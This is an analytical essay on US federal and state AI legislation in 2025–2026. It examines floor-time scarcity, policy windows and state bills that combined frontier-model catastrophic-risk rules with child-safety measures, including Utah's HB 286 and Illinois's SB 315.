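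The other way to get around the shortage of floor time is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation act. The larger bill already has floor time, so the addition needs almost none of its own. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes very limited guardrails on military and intelligence uses of AI that became law as part of the defence act for 2026.

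A proposal can fail even when it could be attached to a bill that is guaranteed floor time. In late 2025 technology companies and the White House's AI chief wanted the same defence act to stop states from regulating AI. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Earlier that year senators had voted 99–1 to remove a similar provision from the budget bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Both bills already had a place on the calendar, so the proposal failed for lack of support.

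### Business that cannot wait

Legislative leaders start each session with part of the calendar already committed. In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving*, Adler and Wilkerson distinguish discretionary bills from compulsory business, mainly annual spending bills and the renewal of expiring laws and programmes. Leaders can put off a bill on software used in hiring indefinitely, but the government shuts down if they delay the spending bills too long.

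Congress also passes fewer but much longer laws than it used to. According to Adler and Wilkerson, it passed an average of about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s. Over the same period, the text grew from around 2,600 pages per term to well over 6,000, so the average law went from about 3.5 pages to more than 13. An AI proposal may therefore have a better chance now as one section of a large bill than as a bill of its own, and two AI proposals can be sections of the same bill.

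Adler and Wilkerson's distinction implies that an AI law with an expiry date would make AI compulsory business for Congress. If a law requiring developers to test their models expired after five years, Congress would have to return to the subject then, whether or not the public still cared about it.

Presidents and prime ministers face a similar constraint. In *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) studied the post-war annual speeches in which the governments of Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States set out their plans. They found strong evidence that governments concentrated on fewer issues overall when they gave more attention to the economy, defence, international affairs or the running of government. They had expected the same of law and order but did not find strong evidence for it. After the September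 2001 attacks, for example, attention in the United States shifted from the environment and civil liberties to national security.

One way to measure how widely a government spreads its attention is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each subject's share of the agenda, and e^H is the number of equally prominent subjects that would give the same spread. Suppose the economy takes up 40% of a speech, while health, schools, the environment and AI take up 15% each. Then H is about 1.50, and e^H is about 4.5. If a recession raises the economy to 60% and leaves the others with 10% each, e^H drops to 3.4. If AI instead rises from 15% to 20% and the other subjects shrink in proportion, e^H rises slightly, to 4.6.

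The finding is therefore partly arithmetic, because an agenda narrows whenever a subject with a large share grows, and most of these core subjects already have large shares. The more substantial claim is that some subjects take priority, since a government can postpone AI but not a war. AI's main competitor for a leader's attention is then an economic or security crisis, which would leave less room for work on both bias and extinction. AI could avoid this if leaders came to see it as part of defence or the economy, though some AI concerns fit those descriptions much better than others.

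### How AI bills have fared in Congress

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, searched the official records of 82,967 bills from the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, to the 119th, which ends in January 2027. They found 558 bills (0.7%) with AI in the title, and 14 of those (2.5%) became law.

That rate is about normal. The first five of these six Congresses enacted roughly 1,750 laws, or about 2.1% of the bills from all six, and laws from the unfinished sixth will raise that share a little. With only 14 successes, the underlying rate for AI bills could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4%, so there is no sign that they do worse than other bills.

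The 14 laws also make up less than 1% of everything Congress enacted. That is too little for AI laws to have crowded one another out by filling Congress's total capacity. They could still compete if leaders limited AI to a small share of that capacity.

A title search misses a good deal of AI legislation. It doesn't find AI provisions inside a defence act, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't mention AI in its name. LegisLetter's *AI Regulation*, a guide for people writing to Congress, calls that act the only AI bill that is already law. Le and colleagues' title search finds 14 others but would probably miss this one. Searching the text of bills gives higher numbers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation in the 116th Congress alone that focused on AI or contained language about it.

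Bills also change after their sponsors name them. Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) gives the example of the Tsunami Warning, Education, and Research Act, a bill of about 30 pages that Congress later used to pass a huge law on medical research. *Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills* argues that counting successful bills misjudges what a congressional office has achieved, because offices often care more about getting their language into some law than about passing their own bill. Some of the text of a failed AI bill may therefore have passed as part of another bill.

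The search can also count bills that don't address a risk, such as one to train more AI engineers, because they have AI in their titles. The 14 laws are therefore a poor guide to how much Congress has done about either present harms or catastrophe.

### September 2026

AI bills seemed better placed than ever to compete for floor time in September 2026, when alarm about advanced AI was high. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, and they had several bills to choose from. One, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Another, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch"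 and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still negotiating their AI safety legislation. An Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted it. The researcher warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. According to LaCasse, sources told reporters that the legislation was the only realistic hope of an AI safety law before the November elections.

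None of these bills became law before the elections. Politicians gave different reasons for expecting that, which Roll Call reported in the middle of the month:

| Politician | Reason | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Called the danger a "hoax" and opposed restrictions on AI companies | Opposition |
| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | Companies could regulate themselves, and a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China | Opposition |
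| Ted Cruz, Senate Commerce chairman | Unsure whether the two parties could agree | Lack of agreement |
| John Barrasso, Senate majority whip | Little time, other priorities and no proposal far enough along for a vote | Time and lack of agreement |
| John Thune, Senate majority leader | Unsure his own bill would gain traction with so much else going on | Mostly time |

A bill's failure supports the zero-sum claim only if the legislature lacked time for it. If the president would veto the bill, clearing everything else from the calendar wouldn't make it law.

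The House was in fact short of time. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that the House had about one month of working days between early June and November, with spending bills, a highway bill and a farm bill all waiting. The House then lost some of those days to a dispute unrelated to AI. At the end of June, Republicans who wanted a strict voter ID law blocked the defence bill, and the leadership cancelled votes and sent members home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

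But in September the House gave up scheduled voting time. It had already passed a bill to fund the government until 11 December, by 370 votes to 48, so its most urgent compulsory business was done. The leadership then cancelled the last two weeks of September votes, which left four days of business before the elections, as The Pulse of NH's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026) reports. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but he didn't.

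A legislature that goes home early has time to spare. The Republican Thomas Massie accused Johnson of leaving to avoid a vote on files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and members facing an election obviously wanted to campaign. Whatever the reason, no other AI bill had taken up the cancelled days. The defence, surveillance and farm bills also had to wait (Semafor, *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business*, 2026).

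The argument that time was short is stronger for the Senate, which planned to stay about two weeks longer. Thune had meant to use September for bills on cryptocurrency and college sports, and possibly a step towards a party-line spending bill, according to Semafor's *Republicans punt Trump’s difficult agenda to fall* (2026). An AI bill would have competed with those for floor time. But several senators told Roll Call that Republicans hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch, which suggests many of them didn't want floor time for it.

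John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned to avoid the problem by seeking unanimous consent for a bill on an AI kill switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably after them. Even if no senator had objected, his bill would have reached a House that was leaving the next day.

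Opposition and shortage of time are harder to separate than the table implies, because opposition uses up time. The Klobuchar bill might have needed only an afternoon of Senate time if the president and both parties had supported it. It could have needed a week or more if it had determined opponents, and Thune would have had to give up cryptocurrency or college sports to make room. A senator who says there is no time for a bill may mean there is no time to fight over it. Still, two more weeks in Washington would probably not have produced a law that September, while support from Trump and Johnson might have. The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence for the zero-sum claim.

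It is even weaker evidence about competition between AI concerns. Most of the leading bills dealt with the dangers of the most advanced models, so if one had displaced another, both would have been remedies for catastrophic risk. The exception was the electricity measure, which News From The States gave a plausible chance. Its sponsors didn't need to defeat the safety bills to get a vote, since those bills had stalled for other reasons.

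### After the elections

Congress returned in mid-November and had less than three weeks of scheduled work left by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes a list of its main tasks: a deal to keep the government open after 11 December, the defence bill, the farm bill, nominations, and legislation on permits, college athletics and share trading by members of Congress. The list doesn't include AI. Its first four items are recurring business of some kind, and leaders chose the other three.

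Recurring business had piled up because Congress had postponed it. In early September, the House had approved only three of the 12 annual spending bills, and none had reached the Senate floor, according to Lee (2026) in *On the Hill*. This backlog is the clearest sign that legislative time was short in 2026. With a shutdown deadline so close, even a leader who wanted an AI law would have struggled to find a week for it.

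The defence bill did cover AI. In August, The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) listed AI, Taiwan and supply chains among the bill's main subjects. After the elections, the dispute was over limits on AI chip exports. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to pass a version that wouldn't harm the chip industry. So the AI question that got time in a crowded session concerned defence and China, as Jennings and colleagues' work suggests it would. This doesn't show that chips displaced safety testing, because a large bill can cover both, and Congress might have left testing out even without the chip dispute.

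### Fifty other legislatures

State legislatures look far less constrained. State legislators introduced 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Using a broader count, the R Street Institute cites more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025. Three years earlier, according to *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024), legislators in just 17 states had introduced AI bills or resolutions.

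These counts cover a step where almost nothing is scarce, so they reveal little about floor time. Many state legislatures have less floor time than Congress. Texas, for instance, holds a regular session of 140 days every two years. But the states work in parallel, so time Colorado spends on insurance software doesn't reduce the time Utah has for chatbots, and the country can end up with laws on both. Campaigners who can't get a concern onto the floor in one state can try another.

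There is some evidence that AI competes with other issues for attention in state legislatures. Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues, in a 2024 article on the politics of state AI legislation, found that states adopted less AI policy when inflation and unemployment rose. One would expect this if economic trouble takes up a legislature's attention, as it narrows a national government's agenda. The prospects of AI bills on bias and on catastrophic risk would then rise and fall together, because a recession would hold both back.

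There may be explanations other than attention. Legislators may hesitate to put new duties on companies when voters are losing jobs, or they may lack the money to enforce a new law. Inflation tends to rise across the whole country at once, so a year of high inflation may have differed from other years in many ways that affected AI policy. Unemployment could also have the opposite effect in future if voters come to blame AI for it.

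### When one AI bill takes another's place

Suppose a chamber has time for 10 more bills this session and 30 are ready, including one on chatbots and children and one on catastrophic risk. If leaders choose at random, each bill has a 10 in 30 chance, or 33%. If they choose the children's bill, the catastrophic-risk bill's chance falls to 9 in 29, or 31%. The drop is small because the catastrophic-risk bill was also competing with 28 others.

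If leaders think that one AI bill a year is enough, a second AI bill's chance of passing drops from 33% to zero. If they decide to hold an "AI week" and pass several bills together, its chance goes up. Time is equally short in every case, so how much AI bills displace one another depends on whether leaders treat AI as a single subject with its own quota, much as a newspaper with one AI reporter does.

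To find out, a researcher would need bills that were out of committee, had enough votes to pass and faced no veto threat. None of the September bills met that standard. The researcher would then look for sessions in which one AI bill got a vote for reasons unrelated to the others, perhaps because of a lawsuit, and compare the remaining AI bills with equally ready bills on other subjects. If the AI bills failed about as often as the rest, they were only competing with bills in general. A higher failure rate would mean the first AI bill probably displaced them, and a lower rate would mean it probably helped them.

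Sudden losses of legislative time could be used to test for displacement, as the Olympics were in research on disaster news. The House lost several days to the quarrel over voter ID, which had nothing to do with AI. One such episode proves nothing, but Congress and state legislatures have lost many days to walkouts, storms and leadership fights. If AI bills that were due for a vote on those days usually passed a few weeks later, the lost time only delayed them. If leaders kept one AI bill and abandoned another, that would be much better evidence of displacement than a senator's remark that the calendar was full.

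## Does a policy window opened by one AI concern admit others?

The AI safety bills that stalled in September 2026 did so more for lack of support than for lack of time, and support can arrive suddenly. Kingdon's theory of policy windows tries to explain when this happens. The important questions for the AI dispute are which concerns policymakers act on once a window is open, and whether adding a second concern can make them less likely to act on the first.

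### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon based his theory on 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He concluded that work on problems, work on proposals and political change happen largely separately, and he called these three processes streams.

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. They may do so because of statistics, a focusing event, or complaints about an existing programme. For example, teenagers were talking to chatbots about their troubles before lawsuits over several suicides made this a political problem.

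In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants one. Kingdon compared this process to a "primeval soup" in which ideas collide and combine, and most disappear. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, lists technical feasibility, cost and acceptable values among the criteria that determine which ideas survive. Advocates also have to get other specialists used to an idea, which Kingdon called softening up.

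The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. An election can make a proposal viable overnight, even though the problem and the proposal haven't changed.

Kingdon calls the advocates who join the streams policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, money or reputation in a proposal, and they often have the proposal before they look for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, presented it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a cure for pollution and then as a way to save fuel. Someone who wants independent audits of AI models could likewise cite the risk of biological weapons one year and harm to children the next.

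Policy windows open when problems or politics change. Some open on a known date, such as after an election or when a law is about to expire, while others follow a disaster. They can close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt fails and nobody wants to try again, when the event fades from the news, when the people in office change, or when nobody has a proposal ready. Advocates of rules on catastrophic AI risk therefore have reason to write their bill before a scandal about AI and children opens a window, and to fear that a small chatbot law will satisfy officials and close it.

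The standard criticism is that a window is easiest to identify afterwards. An observer can explain a bill's passage by saying the window was open, and its failure by saying the window was closed or the advocates lacked skill, so no result counts against the theory. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the signs of an open window in advance, such as a widely reported death, a bill already out of committee and a governor who hasn't opposed it. The researcher would then compare how often bills pass with and without those signs.

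Critics also doubt that the streams are as separate as Kingdon thought. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that Illinois senators heard evidence in April 2026 on a bill that OpenAI had initiated. The bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety requirements that followed European Union rules or an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was both supplying a proposal and acting as an interest group. An open window can therefore let in a company's preferred law as well as those its critics want.

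### Federal strategy before ChatGPT

Schiff's study was an early application of the theory to AI. It examined 63 documents from between 2016 and 2020 that the US government had selected as important to its AI strategy. Schiff went through about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames they mentioned.

Ethics appeared in almost all the documents (57), as did innovation (59), while competition between countries appeared in 37. All three appeared together in 36. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Some documents discussed public trust mainly as a way to get people to adopt AI, so they included ethics because it served another goal.

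The documents also showed little sign that scandals had opened a policy window. About 96% of the focusing events they mentioned concerned developments such as technical advances, military rivalry or the adoption of AI by industry. They rarely mentioned cases of biased facial recognition and sexist hiring software, although these had been widely publicized.

Schiff suggests that ethical concerns often lacked a proposal that officials considered both workable and acceptable. Engineers can offer a technical fix for some privacy problems, but reducing inequality might require changes to taxes or welfare. If this is right, a concern can enter the discussion alongside a more popular one and still lead to no policy, because nobody has written a suitable measure.

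Schiff did all the labelling alone, and the documents came almost entirely from the executive branch and predated ChatGPT. The counts also can't show whether ethics would have received more space if innovation had received less. They are better evidence of the difference between mentioning a concern and acting on it than of whether one concern displaces another.

### What can happen to two concerns

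Suppose a scandal about chatbots and children opens a policy window, and advocates also have a proposal on catastrophic risk ready. Each possible outcome fits one of the positions in the dispute, but can also be explained by factors other than attention.

| Outcome | Position it supports | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A law on children passes alone | Displacement, or dependence on the stage if the two concerns had helped each other get a hearing | The catastrophic-risk proposal would have failed anyway |
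| One law covers both | Spillover | Both would have passed separately |
| A joined bill fails | Displacement, because one concern cost the other a law | Neither would have passed separately |

Combining two concerns in one bill can also help one and hurt the other. Suppose rules to protect children have a 60% chance of passing alone, rules on catastrophic risk have a 10% chance, and a bill containing both has a 25% chance. Combining them raises the chance of rules on catastrophic risk by 15 percentage points and lowers the chance of rules to protect children by 35. People who fear a catastrophe would want the combined bill, while parents would want separate bills. If the combined bill attracted enough extra supporters to have a 70% chance, both groups would gain.

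In 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah tried to address catastrophic AI risk and child safety in the same bills, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The bills built on laws that California and New York enacted in 2025, which require developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The four bills would also require developers to publish a plan for protecting children.

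The definitions in the Illinois version, SB 3261, show how much the two subjects have in common. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control. A child safety risk is the risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress.

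Companies would have had to cover these risks in a published plan. Of the 13 items the bill lists for such plans, six apply only to large frontier developers, three only to large chatbot providers and four to both. The four common items include responding to incidents and following national standards. The two groups would also have shared a system for reporting incidents. But the bill needed separate definitions, revenue thresholds and risk assessments for each group. Writing one law instead of two would have saved some work, but probably less than supporters of shared remedies might hope.

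### Utah's joined bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who used to work at Google, unveiled HB 286 in January 2026. It would have required developers of frontier models to publish risk assessments and plans for public safety and child protection, and to report safety incidents to the state. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Fiefia was also preparing a separate bill on chatbots and minors. He told reporters that both bills came from the same concern that AI was already shaping children's lives (KSL, *Deadly AI relationships with children?*, 2026).

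Fiefia made the same connection when he presented HB 286 to a House committee. He described the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and argued that OpenAI had rushed out the version Raine used because it wanted to keep up with a competitor. People who fear a catastrophe also blame competition for careless releases, so the same case could support rules on both child safety and catastrophic risk. Fiefia had already removed mandatory outside audits from the bill. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Route Fifty's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*.

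TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that HB 286 "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical requirements for frontier models. It argued that putting both in one framework made several provisions unworkable. The objection has some merit, since the two subjects call for different tests. But the bill required companies to describe their own precautions and did not prescribe one test for both.

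In a one-line memo to Utah's legislative leaders on 12 February, seen by the Deseret News, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". The memo gave no reason. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, with an exception for protecting children. HB 286 combined child protections with rules on frontier models, and the White House still opposed it, so including the child protections did not extend the exception to the frontier-model rules.

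Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, later said that HB 286 would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids". Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, said it departed from Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Cullimore had raised a similar doubt in January, so the White House may not have changed his mind.

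Leaders instead backed Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, which passed the House and cleared a Senate committee. It would require consent before chatbots use minors' data, forbid responses that encourage self-harm, and require chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

Schultz's remark is the most direct evidence from the four states that a joined bill can fail because of its second subject. He treated protecting children as a reason to act, but also as the limit of what the state should do. This doesn't mean that children's safety displaced catastrophic risk, since a bill on frontier models alone would have faced the same objection from the White House, and Fiefia might have struggled to win a unanimous committee vote without including children. It is more likely that catastrophic risk displaced the child-protection plans, which might have survived in a separate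 bill.

Some parents did not regard HB 438 as a substitute for HB 286, the frontier bill. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide after TikTok showed him videos about suicide, signed a letter with eight other parents asking the state's leaders to reconsider HB 286. She regarded it as a child-safety measure too, and thought that without it AI companies would still have no basic duty of transparency.

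The public seemed to support HB 286. In a January poll commissioned by the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that campaign on AI safety, more than 90% of Utah voters supported each part of the bill. In a survey by Utah's Sutherland Institute, 80% said that parents were primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, but 87% wanted at least some regulation of AI businesses. In Kingdon's terms, Fiefia had a problem, a proposal and a favourable public, so before the memo an observer could easily have thought the window was open. But the people with power over the bill were against it.

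### Illinois separates the subjects

In Illinois, by contrast, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen presented the joined bill, SB 3261, at the April hearing along with two narrower ones. SB 3262 would have restricted certain AI features for minors who lacked an adult's permission, and SB 3312 dealt only with frontier models. Her colleagues could therefore consider the subjects together or separately.

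Witnesses still argued for them together. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project cited lawsuits by families who had lost children, warnings that models might help novices build biological weapons, and cyberattacks that used AI. The group had helped pay for the Utah poll in favour of a combined bill, but in Illinois it helped shape a law that left out protections for children.

That law was SB 315, which Edly-Allen sponsored in the Senate. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had also introduced the House version of the joined bill. The version of SB 315 that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, kept the duties on catastrophic risk but dropped the child-protection plan. Five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark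 AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most significant difference from the laws in California and New York. Illinois passed a requirement that Fiefia had removed from HB 286 to make the bill more acceptable in Utah, so it is hard to blame the bill's failure simply on strictness.

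The removal of one subject may not be the reason SB 315 succeeded, because the bill was also less restrictive than SB 3261. SB 3261 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, while SB 315 relies on publication, incident reports and audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, though TechNet objected to the audits. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills on frontier models tended to become law when they were modest and resembled what companies already did, while the most demanding ones failed.

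Children remained on the Illinois agenda. On the day the Senate passed SB 315, it also passed SB 316, which would require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in users of AI companions and direct those users to help. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the same package included bills on rent-setting software, AI grading in schools and the sale of personal data. All of them went to the House.

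So an open policy window can admit several concerns through separate bills. This is evidence against the idea that a chamber will have room for only one AI measure, and it is consistent with what might happen if leaders set aside an "AI week". It is weaker evidence of spillover, because a Senate with a large Democratic majority might have passed each bill anyway after months of hearings.

### Nebraska and Tennessee

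Nebraska offers the closest comparison between a joined bill and a narrower one. The joined bill, LB 1083, covered large frontier developers and chatbots with at least 10 million monthly users. The Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2026) justified it by citing risks to public safety and to children. The narrower bill, LB 1185, dealt only with conversational AI. Both went to the same committee, which scheduled their hearings for the same day in February.

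LB 1185 was ready for floor debate by 18 February. LB 1083 wasn't ready until 24 March, although a senator had named it a priority bill, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). The legislature postponed both bills indefinitely on 17 April, but it had already added parts of LB 1185 to LB 525, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026). Nebraska was among the states that enacted chatbot laws that year.

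The chatbot measure did better than LB 1083 in the same state, committee and session, which suggests the frontier rules made LB 1083 harder to pass. This doesn't show that joining them to child protection was a mistake, because Nebraska had no equivalent bill on frontier models alone, and such a bill might have made even less progress. LB 1083 may also have run out of time, since it became ready for debate less than a month before the legislature disposed of it.

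Tennessee's joined bill, HB 1898, went further than the others. It had 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat, and nobody voted against it in four of its five recorded committee votes. According to StateScoop (2026), an analyst told a state advisory council that legislators had narrowed the bill considerably after the White House reviewed it. The House passed it and the Senate received it on 20 April, but the Senate's own version was dead four days later. The State of Tennessee (2026) confirmed in a research plan that the bill did not pass.

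The same plan describes a bill on AI and suicide that did not address frontier models. The bill would have made knowingly training an AI to encourage suicide, among other harms, a felony, but it became law only as a request for a study. A measure aimed at an emotive harm can therefore get through a policy window but be greatly weakened first.

| State | Joined bill | How far it got | What happened to a narrower measure |
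|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 3261 | Committee hearing | SB 315, on catastrophic risk, became law |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Ready for floor debate | Parts of LB 1185, on chatbots, went into another bill |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Passed the House | A bill on training AI to encourage suicide became a study |
| Utah | HB 286 | Approved by a House committee | HB 438, on chatbots, passed the House |

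### What four bills can show

None of the four joined bills became law in that form, but most bills fail. If each had a one-in-five chance of passing regardless of its structure, all four would fail about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Even if each had a 50% chance, all four would fail about 6% of the time.

Party control also confounds the comparison with Illinois's SB 315. Democrats run Illinois, while Republicans dominate the other three legislatures and had more reason to heed a Republican president. When a reporter asked Edly-Allen about Trump's threats against state AI laws, she replied that Illinois was "pretty independent". A memo had been enough in Utah, but Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found that the White House had not yet sued any state or withheld money from one under the December order.

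The timing also differed. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and according to CSIS, the Trump administration's concern about frontier models rose significantly afterwards. Utah's bill had stalled by then, and the bills in Nebraska and Tennessee died the same month. Illinois voted in May. Its legislators may have been responding to alarm about advanced AI, and so had less need to cite harm to children to make their bill seem urgent.

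Chatbot laws passed more widely. Levy lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that enacted them in 2026. Many of the new rules require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, limit how they interact with minors or give parents more control. But keeping child safety separate from other AI issues didn't guarantee success. The Florida House refused to advance a package from Governor Ron DeSantis that included parental controls on companion chatbots, and its speaker said that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. The outcome was similar in Utah, but the Florida package had no rules on frontier models that could explain its failure.

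Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, say that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen" in state capitols. They counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states, while only six states were considering bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models. These counts don't establish the displacement that the phrase suggests. Only two states had enacted frontier laws before, so six more attempts could equally mean that interest in both subjects was growing.

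These states offer little evidence that concern for children will either help pass rules on catastrophic risk or keep them from passing. Federal opposition explains more of Utah's result than competition between the two concerns does, and Illinois passed its frontier law while also working on chatbots.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Kingdon thought this kind of political change could open a window, and because the date is known in advance, researchers can say when the window might have opened without waiting for a law to pass. Mike Johnson and John Thune, who controlled the floor when AI safety bills stalled in September, will no longer decide what gets a vote, but Trump can still veto whatever passes.

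The unfinished bills of 2026 will have expired, but their drafts and authors will remain. Most of the prominent bills deal with a single kind of risk. The testing bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and the kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran both deal with the dangers of advanced models. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

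Lieu also combined AI concerns in the wide-ranging package he put together with Jay Obernolte. Democrats will now chair the committees that would have to approve it, and they can keep the whole package or only the parts they like.

The Trump administration has asked for a different combination from the one the four states tried. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress, in a single framework, to protect children, intellectual property and free speech and to override state AI laws the administration considers burdensome. Such a law would use a popular cause to advance an unpopular one, as Fiefia tried to do, but the unpopular cause would be deregulation. If Congress overrode the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois without replacing them, a policy window opened by harm to children would leave the country with fewer rules on catastrophic risk.

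Obernolte's bill with Lori Trahan proposes another exchange. It would temporarily override state laws in return for published safety frameworks. CSIS argues that the state laws could provide a model for such a federal standard. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

Democratic leaders could also hold votes on separate bills for child safety and frontier models, as Illinois did, so that a veto of one would not block the other. Trump exempted child safety from his order against state AI laws, so he would probably be more likely to sign that bill. The frontier-model bill would then have to win his signature without the help of the child safety provisions.
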